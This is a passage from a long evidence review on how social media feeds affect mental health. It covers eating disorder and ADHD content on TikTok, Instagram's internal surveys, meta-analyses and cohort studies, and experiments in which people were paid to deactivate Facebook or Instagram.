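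A single post can also combine helpful and harmful material. Half of the 250 recovery posts that Griffiths and colleagues analysed could reinforce an eating disorder, and an earlier analysis they cite found diet culture in 44% of 241 recovery posts. But 58% of the 250 contained material that supported recovery, such as a woman challenging her guilt about an extra biscuit, and 28% contained mixed messages, such as crediting an app with the creator's recovery. Some posts fell into more than one category. One researcher led the coding, which involved interpretation.

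It is less clear whether recovery videos help. Among the 42 patients, the share of recovery videos in a feed was almost unrelated to symptom severity (a correlation of −.08). With so few patients, the study could again have missed a modest link. The videos might also help some patients and harm others, or sicker patients might seek out more of them and benefit. Either pattern could produce a correlation close to zero.

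### When healthy eating becomes restriction

Food advice that is sound for most viewers can be dangerous for a few. Someone who wants more energy might watch a series of videos, all presented as health advice, cut out one food after another, and receive praise for discipline as their diet shrinks.

Surveys suggest that most people who follow such content feel they benefit. In *The Impact of Social Media on Disordered Eating*, a survey in Israel, 68% of social media users followed accounts about food, eating or health. Most participants reported healthier habits, such as drinking more water and eating more vegetables, while 16% described negative effects such as skipping meals. The healthier habits also included eating less overall, which would be a warning sign in someone already underweight.

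*TikTok and Instagram as Putative Social Media in Promoting Healthy Eating Habits* surveyed young people and found that about 69% had watched or followed accounts about healthy eating. Nearly two thirds of those said the accounts encouraged them and helped them look after their health. But these followers were also more likely than others to screen positive for a possible eating disorder and to say they were terrified of gaining weight.

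People who fear gaining weight have a reason to follow healthy eating accounts, so this link doesn't show that the accounts caused the fear. But it makes the followers' praise harder to interpret, because a person with anorexia may experience restricting food as looking after themselves, and an account that encouraged it would seem helpful to them.

People trying to recover say the same content is hard to escape. In *Caught in the Algorithm*, an essay for the Canadian eating disorder organisation NEDIC, a woman in treatment recalls her feed filling with cleanses and "wellness" programmes, but says she had also started to notice them more. Some of the Loughborough interviewees felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders.

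The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a larger survey. According to its *Social Media Community Report* (2026), almost 2,700 people answered in April 2026, including people with experience of an eating disorder, relatives and professionals. NEDA's *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* reports that 58% found content about bodies or disordered eating hard to avoid even when they tried. People who said social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviour spent almost the same amount of time online as those who said it hadn't, but saw different content. The survey was open to anyone with a stake in the subject, so its percentages probably overstate how common these problems are.

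### How accurate is the advice?

Researchers have checked videos about ADHD more closely than most other advice. ADHD involves inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity, and affects roughly 3% to 7% of adults. In *A double-edged hashtag* (Karasavva, Miller and colleagues, 2025), two clinical psychologists assessed the claims in 98 of the most viewed ADHD videos on TikTok and judged that 48.7% of the claims about symptoms matched the diagnostic manual. That figure is generous, because a claim counted as a match if either psychologist approved it.

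The errors followed a pattern. At least one psychologist thought that 68.5% of the claims that failed described normal human experience. That works out at about 35% of all the claims:

0.513 × 0.685 ≈ 0.35

Only 4% of the videos acknowledged that a claim might not apply to everyone with ADHD, and 1% acknowledged that people without ADHD might have the same experience. Half the creators were selling something or asking for money. A video about losing your keys can appeal to nearly everyone, so creators have a reason to describe symptoms broadly even if they don't mean to mislead.

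Sieferle, Guidi and colleagues (2025), in *Quality and Perception of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Content on TikTok*, judged whole videos and got a similar result. Of the 125 most-liked videos, they classed 50% as misleading, 30% as personal experience and 19% as useful. Few gave viewers anything to do, and the videos averaged 5% on a standard test of whether health material helps people take action.

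A systematic review from the University of East Anglia (2026) covered more than 5,000 posts about mental health, autism and ADHD. It reports that 52% of ADHD videos and 41% of autism videos on TikTok were inaccurate, while inaccuracy averaged 22% on YouTube and just under 15% on Facebook. Among ADHD videos on TikTok, 3% of those made by professionals contained misinformation, compared with 55% of those made by other people.

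Rates in the review ranged from 0% to 56% depending on the topic and platform, according to Euronews (2026). The National Elf Service's *Scrolling for answers* reports that only five of the review's 27 studies covered TikTok and only four concerned ADHD. The 52% figure matches the result of an earlier study of 100 ADHD videos, so it may come from that study alone. TikTok called the review "flawed" and said that it removes harmful health misinformation, according to Newswav's *More than half of TikTok ADHD content is misinformation*. But researchers using different samples and rules have repeatedly found that about half of popular ADHD videos are misleading, so the figure is probably about right for those videos, though it is weak evidence about advice on anxiety or sleep.

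In *Misinformation mayhem*, Schiros, Bowman and Antshel (2025) randomly assigned 490 students with some ADHD symptoms but no diagnosis to watch about 12 minutes of inaccurate ADHD videos, accurate ones or videos about sleep, all with the same presenter. Students who saw the inaccurate videos then scored about 0.55 SD lower on ADHD knowledge than the sleep group, but were almost 0.9 SD more confident in their answers. Accurate videos also raised confidence, but did not significantly improve knowledge compared with the sleep videos.

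Students also rated the inaccurate videos more entertaining than the accurate ones. If that holds outside the laboratory, a system that predicts engagement would tend to rank inaccurate advice higher, even if it doesn't measure accuracy.

The inaccurate videos increased students' intentions to seek proven treatments by about 0.4 SD and unproven ones by about 0.3 SD. The first effect could be a benefit if it led students who needed an assessment to see a doctor. Some may have needed one, since these students had untreated symptoms at a level typical of young adults with a diagnosis.

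### Self-diagnosis

Many people who recognise themselves in a video about a mental health condition don't conclude that they have it. Sieferle and colleagues examined 600 comments on six popular ADHD videos. In 37% of them, commenters identified with the behaviour shown, but they claimed to have ADHD in only 5%. Commenters aren't typical viewers, and some people may conclude that they have ADHD without saying so.

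Karasavva and colleagues asked 843 students how confident they were that they did or didn't have ADHD, then showed them five of the best and five of the worst videos. Some students without ADHD also chose to watch a psychologist's explanation afterwards. In this group, confidence that they didn't have ADHD fell from 5.15 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale after the videos (about 0.28 SD), then rose to 5.06 after the explanation. No group watched unrelated videos, so part of the fall could have come from answering the question twice.

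*Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, although it tested a workshop and not a feed. The study randomly assigned 215 healthy young adults to 30 minutes of awareness material about ADHD, the same material with an added lesson, or a session about sleep. People who received only the ADHD material believed more strongly that they had ADHD than the sleep group did, immediately afterwards and a week later, although their reported symptoms hadn't changed.

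The added lesson explained the nocebo effect, in which expecting to be ill leads people to notice ordinary discomforts and treat them as symptoms. The lesson immediately halved the increase in self-diagnosis, and a week later the increase had disappeared. Adding such a lesson to awareness material can therefore limit self-diagnosis, at least in a classroom.

A video feed could have a weaker effect than the workshop, because few videos ask viewers to write about whether their experiences might indicate ADHD, as the workshop did. The effect could also be stronger, because the workshop happened once and a feed can repeat the suggestion every day.

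Self-diagnosis can be helpful. Sandra and colleagues describe ADHD as overdiagnosed in some groups and underdiagnosed in others, including women and adults. A woman whose doctors missed the condition for years may benefit from a video that prompts her to ask for an assessment. But self-diagnosis can do harm when people settle on the wrong explanation and don't look for another. For example, someone whose poor concentration comes from depression could spend months following ADHD advice.

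### When ordinary life looks like failure

Self-improvement content might also do harm by encouraging people to measure their everyday lives. A viewer who had never thought about their mornings hears that successful people follow a routine, starts checking whether they followed theirs, and sees an ordinary morning as a failure. This resembles self-objectification, except that the viewer monitors their sleep, mood or productivity instead of their looks.

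People who take up a lot of self-help advice could feel disappointed on most days even if they follow it well. Suppose someone adopts ten daily habits from ten videos and keeps each one on four days out of five. If the lapses are independent, they will keep all ten on about 11% of days (0.8¹⁰) and fall short of their own standard on the rest.

Some people with eating disorders describe this pressure even about recovery. One of Parnell and colleagues' interviewees watched other people's recovery videos and concluded, "I'm just not working hard enough". In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a participant with experience of an eating disorder described online competition over "who can recover the fastest". In *Importance of digital media designs for mental health*, Saukko draws attention to apps' monitoring features and competitive streams as well as their content. Loughborough University's *How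 to feel safe while using social media rather than quitting outright* summarises another of Saukko's studies, which contrasts "digital cocooning", in which people felt safe, with competitive networking, which fuelled pressure and exclusion.

These accounts come largely from people whose illness already involves harsh self-scrutiny, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. Saukko also cautions in *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* that such interviews can't show that social media causes eating disorders or relapse. The wider concern is plausible, since Karasavva and colleagues found that a third of claims about ADHD describe normal experience. Sandra and colleagues' results are slight evidence against its strongest form, because participants changed what they believed about themselves but didn't report more symptoms.

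Evidence on general self-help content is limited. Jamie and colleagues excluded general wellness videos from their mental health category. Research on TikTok and eating disorders most often analyses what videos contain, according to a review by Griffiths and colleagues, and the accuracy studies of ADHD videos do much the same. None of the experiments described here showed people a feed of morning routines, productivity tips or advice on discipline and then measured their self-esteem. If seeing an enviable routine affects viewers as other upward comparisons on social media do, they might feel worse by about 0.24 SD just afterwards. But routines are easier to copy than physical features, and some viewers will sleep better after trying one.

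## What do surveys and long-term studies of social media use report?

Most of the experiments on appearance videos and health advice end within minutes, so they can't show whether repeated bad moments lead to a lasting condition. To find out, researchers have to ask people about their own experience or follow them for months or years. Instagram privately questioned its users between 2019 and 2021. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made public a now-famous line from Instagram's slides: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

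### One in three of whom?

The slide summarised a 2019 survey. The company's notes on it, in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, explain how it worked:

1. The survey asked each user about six difficult experiences, chosen at random from a longer list, and whether they had had them in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else.
2. Anyone who said yes could get further questions about one of those experiences.
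3. These included whether Instagram had made the experience better or worse, or had no impact.

The "one in three" therefore refers to teenage girls who had reported body image issues in the past 30 days and then answered the question about Instagram. Fewer than 150 girls across six countries did so. About 32% said Instagram made things worse, 22% said it made things better and 45.5% said it made no difference, so the slide's figure is based on the answers of fewer than 50 girls. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of 150 would only narrow the true figure to between about 25% and 40%.

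Fairplay, an American campaign group, says the same research found that over half of users had body image issues. If that was also true of teenage girls, closer to one in six of all teenage girls would blame Instagram for making such issues worse.

Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), made the point about the denominator in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. She also reported that on the other 11 issues in the survey, girls were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said Instagram made things better and 13% said it made things worse. Boys were more likely to say it helped than hurt on all 12 issues.

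Her correction is right, although Wells and colleagues did say that the slide was about girls "who experience the issues". But the favorable findings come from the same survey and have the same weaknesses. Facebook says in its notes that its methods can't establish causes, and this limit applies to loneliness as much as to body image.

Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in the UK and 6% in the US traced those thoughts to Instagram. Fairplay's summary wrongly gives these figures as percentages of all teenagers. According to Raychoudhury, the share of all the teenagers surveyed was about 1%.

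### Instagram's larger surveys

Two surveys from 2021 are better evidence than the famous slide because they weren't limited to people with a problem. In February, Instagram surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. Fairplay reports that 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, compared with 26% of all users. Among all users, 23% often or always saw posts that made them feel better.

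That summer, Instagram asked a random sample of users whether they had ever felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. The results became public as a court exhibit in 2024. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said it had happened in the past seven days. About 65% of those who reported such an experience said they didn't know the poster, and 15.5% knew them offline. A feed based on predicted interest shows users posts from strangers, but a stranger can also be a celebrity the user chose to follow.

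A girl can report fairly reliably that a post made her feel bad. She can judge much less reliably how she would feel if she had never joined Instagram, because she can't observe that.

### How strong is the link with hours of use?

Academic researchers usually measure how much people use social media, measure their mental health separately, and check whether the two are correlated. They have mostly avoided asking people to judge the cause.

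In the best-known study, published in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. According to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026), digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about .06. The study covered digital technology and wellbeing in general, so it is only indirect evidence about social media and depression.

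Later meta-analyses reached conflicting conclusions. In *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated* (2024), Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues pooled 46 studies of young people and found a negligible link between hours of use and mental health problems. But *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025) found a clear link across 24 studies. Teague and colleagues (2026) also found a clear link after pooling up to 153 studies that followed children and adolescents over time. HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026) gives the range of their results for social media.

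The last column below converts each correlation into the share of people with above-average use who are also worse off than average, assuming both measures follow bell curves. With no correlation, the share would be 50%.

| Analysis | Outcome | Correlation (size) | Heavier users who are worse off than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orben and Przybylski, 2019 | General wellbeing | .06 | 52% |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2022 (226 studies) | General wellbeing | .01 | 50% |
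| The same 226 studies | Depression | .13 | 54% |
| The same 226 studies | Anxiety | .18 | 56% |
| *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders*, 2025 | Mental disorders and suicidal behaviour | .21 | 57% |
| Teague and colleagues, 2026 | Depression, self-injurious thoughts, substance use and other problems | .09 to .21 | 53–57% |

Results vary widely around these averages. Based on the 2025 analysis, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about .45. That analysis counted risky ways of using social media as well as time spent on it.

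A critic quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) called Teague and colleagues' results weak and "likely spuriously high". One reason to take this seriously is that teenagers who are depressed at the start of a study are often still depressed at the end. If depressed teenagers also use social media more, early use will be correlated with later depression even if it has no effect.

### Age, sex and type of use

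The link seems to be strongest in early adolescence. Teague and colleagues found this for depression, according to Epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026). *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne, also estimated that the risks were greatest at ages 12 to 13.

Studies disagree on whether girls are affected more than boys. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours rose. This pattern was less widespread among boys. Ferguson and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, and neither did *Social Media Use and Mental Health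 in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Lien and Feng, 2026), which pooled 59 studies with 547,697 participants.

Differences in how people use social media might explain part of this conflict. *Does gender matter?* linked online self-presentation to more symptoms of anxiety and depression, especially among girls, and online sociability to fewer, especially among boys. A measure of total hours doesn't distinguish between these activities.

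There is less evidence on adults. Users aged 45 and over reported the lowest rates of 21 of the 22 problems in Instagram's summer survey. In the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) cite an analysis of more than 30 European countries, which estimated that greater internet use strongly reduced wellbeing among people born from the late 1990s onward but had almost no effect, or a positive one, among older adults. The analysis covered all internet use, so it is at best a rough guide to how feeds affect adults.

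### Comparing people with themselves

A within-person study helps with the problem of pre-existing differences because it compares each child with that child's own usual level. The method estimates how much each child typically uses social media and how many symptoms they typically have, then tests whether an unusually heavy year comes before an unusually bad one:

next year's symptoms above usual = a × this year's symptoms above usual + b × this year's use above usual

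Here b is the within-person effect of interest. A second equation swaps use and symptoms to test whether a year of worse symptoms leads to heavier use.

The largest recent study of this kind is *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*. Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) analysed four annual assessments of 11,876 American children who were 9 or 10 at the start. These are the effects they found, in SD:

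| Period | Heavier use, then more symptoms | More symptoms, then heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Start to year 1 | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.00 |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

This is evidence against the idea that the whole link comes from unhappy children turning to social media, at least from one year to the next. The children reported their hours, but a parent or other caregiver rated their symptoms, so gloomy children exaggerating both couldn't have produced the result.

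Nagata and colleagues call the later effects medium, using benchmarks designed for this kind of model, but the effects are small in practical terms. An effect of 0.09 SD is less than a quarter of a point on the symptom scale, where the average rose from 1.3 to 1.7 over the three years. Comparing children with themselves also controls only for characteristics that stay constant. Bullying that starts at age 11, for example, could increase both a child's time online and their later symptoms.

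Other within-person studies have found less. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study, with data from 2013 to 2015, that found no effect in either direction. In a Dutch study, problematic use was followed by worse mental health, but more intensive use was not. Social media and the amount of time children spend on it have changed since then, so all three results could be correct.

### Studies of TikTok and body image

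The long-term studies most closely related to body image are much smaller, and Griffiths and colleagues describe two of them in their 2026 review. In one, Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found no significant within-person effects between TikTok use and body image. The study was far too small to settle the question. Even under favourable assumptions, a study of that size would detect an effect of 0.08 SD less than a quarter of the time, and a reliable test would need about 1,200 girls.

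Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates in the nine-week study mentioned earlier, in which disordered eating predicted later engagement with videos about restrictive eating. Both the symptoms and the engagement increased over time. But the analysis didn't separate changes within each woman from differences between women, so it may be that women with more severe problems consistently watch more of these videos. Nagata and colleagues found the reverse order for depression, with social media use coming before symptoms.

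Daily diaries can capture faster changes than annual surveys. Irmer and Schmiedek (2026) had 200 young people in Germany, aged 10 to 14, answer questions every evening for two weeks. On average, their mood was no worse on days when they used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more, though this varied between individuals. Their mood was worse on days when they felt that others were prettier, more popular or happier than they were. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* reports that depressive symptoms increased more in those whose mood suffered more from such comparisons. How strongly their mood reacted to using the apps did not predict an increase. This supports the idea that comparison causes the harm, but the questions covered comparisons at school as well as online, and two weeks is too short to show a lasting condition.

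### The dispute over what it all means

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his co-author Zachary Rausch believe that social media contributed substantially to the rise in depression and anxiety among young people in the 2010s. In 2018, the psychologist Jean Twenge linked the rise to screen time. Candice Odgers, Orben, Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson are more sceptical, for different reasons. Odgers told Michigan Public (2021) that the research is "mostly null".

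Haidt and Rausch's chapter, *Social media is harming adolescents*, relies heavily on comparisons between heavy and light users. In one study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls, they were 2.65 times as likely. The chapter also draws on company documents, on experiments in which people cut back their use, and on studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health after fast internet arrived. However, fast internet brought much more than social media, including games and streaming.

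Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies of social media use. Sceptics cite the correlation of .01 with general wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch reply that this average "blended" different outcomes, and that the correlations were .13 for depression and .18 for anxiety. They have a good case, because a near-zero average that includes people's social lives is no reason to ignore a link with depression.

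A correlation of .13 between social media use and depressive tendencies explains less than 2% of the variation. Sceptics might call that tiny, but how small it seems depends partly on how it is presented. Suppose 10% of teenagers are depressed, and both use and depressive tendencies follow bell curves. With the same correlation, about 13% of the heaviest fifth of users will be depressed, compared with 7% of the lightest fifth, which is almost twice the risk.

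The more serious disagreement is about cause. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that where studies find links over time, they suggest that young people with existing problems use social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch say the three studies Odgers cited don't support this. Nagata and colleagues' results favour Haidt and Rausch's view, while Strickland and colleagues' are closer to Odgers's. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (2025), a study of more than 3,000 people in the UK, found that those with a condition reported spending more time on social media and comparing themselves with others more. These differences could arise whether social media use contributes to mental health conditions or results from them.

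Ferguson analysed data on thousands of British youths and found weak correlations between social media use and poor mental health. In the newsletter post *New Study Demonstrates Weak Correlations Between Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, he argues that other problems in young people's lives cause both. This is a reasonable objection to any simple correlation, but adjusting for other problems can hide a real effect if social media contributes to them, as it might to lost sleep or bullying.

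Two recent cohort studies linked heavier social media use to later depressive symptoms, after adjusting for other factors. In the Melbourne study, adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. In London, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils from age 11 or 12. Those who used social networks for more than three hours a day had 47% higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15 than those who used them for half an hour or less. Factors the researchers didn't measure could still explain either result.

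Evidence that social media harms some individuals wouldn't prove that it caused a national decline in well-being. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), under-25s in 85 of 136 countries are happier now than they were in 2006–2010, although social media has spread almost everywhere. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, under-25s' ratings of their lives fell by an average of 0.86 points out of 10. Haidt and Rausch point to a different survey, in which the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Social media could be a major cause of decline in some countries and not others, but then some difference between those countries would have to explain why.

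The two sides also apply different standards of proof. Haidt and Rausch, who say they are making "the case for the prosecution", ask only whether harm is more likely than not, because they think wrongly declaring social media safe would be the worse mistake. The critic quoted by the Science Media Centre fears that weak findings will be used to justify censorship and restrictive parenting. The two sides also draw on different studies. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on adolescents and social media and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

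### Hours are a poor measure of a feed

Nearly all of this research measures how long or how often people use social media, but doesn't record what they see. People's estimates of their time also agree only moderately with records from their devices. The review *Connected but at Risk* (2025) describes a diary study that used recorded time instead and found no consistent link with body dissatisfaction, whether comparing different people or the same person over time.

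Feeds could affect body image even if time spent on social media barely correlates with it. In Griffiths and colleagues' data donation study, people with eating disorders and healthy people spent practically the same time on TikTok but received very different videos. A study that measured only hours would have found no difference between them. Similarly, if one teenager in ten had a feed that made them feel worse the longer they watched, with a correlation of .2, and time made no difference to the other nine, the correlation across the whole group would be only about .02, which would count as negligible in a meta-analysis.

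Comparing platforms is one crude way to account for the feed's effects. According to the World Happiness Report, Latin American data associated platforms designed for social connection with greater happiness, while platforms driven by algorithmically selected content tended to be associated with less happiness at high rates of use. This is consistent with ranking doing harm, but the platforms also differ in other ways, and lonely people may choose the ones that don't require friends.

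Meta can do much better because it has both people's survey answers and records of their feeds. Its 2023–24 study, which Reuters disclosed, combined the two but couldn't establish which came first. The plan for Instagram's summer 2021 survey already included a count of each respondent's recent views of "negative experience content" and proposed comparing those counts with how people said they felt. The court exhibit contains no results from that comparison.

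## What happens when people cut back or leave?

Researchers can't assign teenagers to years of heavy social media use, but they can pay people to stop for a while. Choosing at random who stops addresses the main weakness of the surveys. But unlike experiments that change only the ranking, these studies measure the effect of a whole app. Someone who leaves Instagram gives up their friends' photographs along with the recommended videos.

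### Paid to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among about 1,600 people, those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing than those who stayed.

Two of the same economists later ran a much larger version with Meta, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered 27% of each group $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt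 happy, depressed or anxious. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

People who stayed away for longer felt slightly better. These are the improvements in SD:

| Measure | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| All three feelings combined | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
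| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Leaving Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile for mood to the 52.4th. Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which psychological programmes such as mindfulness improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. That is about five times the effect of leaving Facebook and seven times the effect of leaving Instagram.

The Instagram result is also less certain. If leaving had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. But the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the result missed the threshold they had set in advance.

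Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the gain for older women or men of any age. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 gained the most. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance. But the result for young women is more believable than most unplanned findings because public concern about Instagram already centred on them. The experiment included nobody under 18, and its measure of mood doesn't cover body dissatisfaction.

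The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook experiment, and fewer than 20,000 were in the main analysis. The sample excludes anyone who wouldn't give up the app for $25 a week, which may include people who rely on it for support and people who can't stop using it.

Allcott and colleagues then checked the usual survey methods against their experimental result, using the same participants. They compared heavy users with light users, and each person with themselves over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a reason to be cautious about the within-person results of Nagata and colleagues, although that study followed children over years, while the experiment followed adults over weeks.

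### Where the time goes

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but spent all of that time on other apps. People spent a few more minutes on each of several alternatives, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter.

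The 0.041 SD is therefore the difference between using Instagram and using a mixture of other apps. Someone who switches from Instagram to TikTok may see nearly as many physique videos as before. If those videos are harmful, this experiment would miss much of the harm.

People who left Instagram felt slightly better, even though the tracking showed that they spent no more time off their phones. This makes it less likely that quitting helps by getting people out of the house, as many assume. Participants in the 2018 experiment said they spent more time offline after quitting, but those were their own estimates.

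### Smaller trials and larger effects

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average improvement was 0.11 SD, but the results ranged from 0.02 SD among 151 people who left Facebook to 0.47 SD among 140 people who gave up social media altogether.

Part of that gap may be real, since people who give up every platform have fewer substitutes. But trials of this size are too imprecise to tell. A trial with 150 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, so it will either miss a smaller effect or probably overestimate it. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.04 SD takes about 20,000 people, so few researchers can study effects this small without a platform's help.

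One smaller trial measured how people felt about their bodies. In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (2023), Thai, Davis and colleagues asked half of a group of 220 students with symptoms of anxiety or depression to limit social media on their phones to an hour a day for three weeks. These students roughly halved their use, and their feelings about their appearance and weight improved more than the control group's.

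This result fits the experiments in which appearance videos made viewers feel worse about their bodies. It also suggests that people may benefit without leaving an app altogether. But the participants were already distressed, so the result may not apply to other young people. They also knew whether they had cut back, which could have influenced the result.

### Knowing that you have quit

Participants know whether they have quit Facebook, and they have usually heard that social media is bad for them, so they may report feeling better because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues report that the average change in their experiment was equivalent to 3.8% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". If about one participant in 26 gave the happier answer only because they expected quitting to help, that would account for the whole effect.

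Their design reduces this risk. Everyone in the control group also quit for a week, so both groups knew they were in a study about leaving. The three questions about mood were also part of a long survey on politics. But people who stayed away for six weeks may still have expected more benefit than people who stayed away for one.

Meta also cited expectations when it abandoned an experiment of its own, according to a lawsuit that US school districts brought against it and other companies. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which measured the effect of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) says that, according to the lawsuit, people who left for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing says that Meta then called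 off further work and internally blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone suggested that the study was flawed because it hadn't overcome expectation effects, according to Fast Company. Some employees disagreed at the time. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", Firstpost reports.

Meta's objection is reasonable, since people have expectations about how a week without Facebook will affect them. But it is a reason to run a better experiment rather than to stop. Meta took part in a better one that autumn, the election study with Allcott and colleagues, which also found that leaving Facebook improved people's mood. Expectations are therefore unlikely to explain everything Project Mercury found, though they may have made the effects look larger. The plaintiffs also chose which internal documents to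 quote, and they have an interest in making the decision to stop look bad.

Withdrawal could distort the results in the opposite direction. If people feel restless or cut off for the first few days, a one-week trial would include much of that discomfort and understate the benefit of leaving. The election study largely avoids this problem because Meta deactivated the accounts on 23 September and the November survey covered only the previous four weeks, by which time any early discomfort had probably passed. The survey therefore doesn't measure how bad the first days were.

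### What a small average can hide

Suppose that an app harms 5% of its users by 0.8 SD and doesn't affect the rest at all. The average effect is:

0.05 × 0.8 SD = 0.04 SD

This is almost exactly what Allcott and colleagues found for Instagram. But very different situations produce the same average:

| Situation | Harmed | Helped | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is slightly worse off | 100% by 0.04 SD | Nobody | 0.04 SD |
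| A few people are badly hurt | 5% by 0.8 SD | Nobody | 0.04 SD |
| Many are hurt and many are helped | 20% by 0.5 SD | 20% by 0.3 SD | 0.04 SD |

In the first situation, hardly anyone would notice the harm. In the second, 50 pupils in a school of 1,000 would have a drop in mood about three times as large as the improvement a typical psychological programme could produce. Parents and clinicians who see those 50 would be right that the app does serious damage, and a researcher who reported a negligible average would also be right. A small average is therefore compatible with serious harm to a few people, but it isn't evidence of such harm, because the first situation would produce the same average.

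More precise averages wouldn't show whether leaving helps a few people a lot. In principle, researchers could look at how widely people's moods vary after leaving, since a large benefit for 5% of people would spread out their scores. But if that benefit were unrelated to how people felt at the start, it would increase the standard deviation by only about 1.5%. With the 13,480 people who completed the Instagram experiment, chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

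The practical alternative is to decide in advance who might be vulnerable and estimate the effect for them separately. The gain of 0.111 SD for young women could equally mean that Instagram harms about one in seven of them by 0.8 SD and doesn't affect the others, or that it harms all of them slightly.

In the 2018 experiment, people who started with worse moods gained more than others from leaving Facebook, but in the much larger 2020 experiments they didn't gain significantly more. This is some evidence against the idea that the harm falls mainly on people who are already unhappy. It is weaker evidence about people with eating disorders, because their feeds differ greatly from other people's and they would make up only a small part of any general sample.

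### A whole campus at once

Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and opened to other American colleges one after another, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared the change in students' mental health at colleges where Facebook had just arrived with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. Anything else that was making students across the country unhappier should have affected both groups.

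Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook arrived. The researchers think Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a recommender system can't have caused this harm. A ranked feed could make such comparisons more frequent, but students could evidently make them without one, by browsing each other's profiles.

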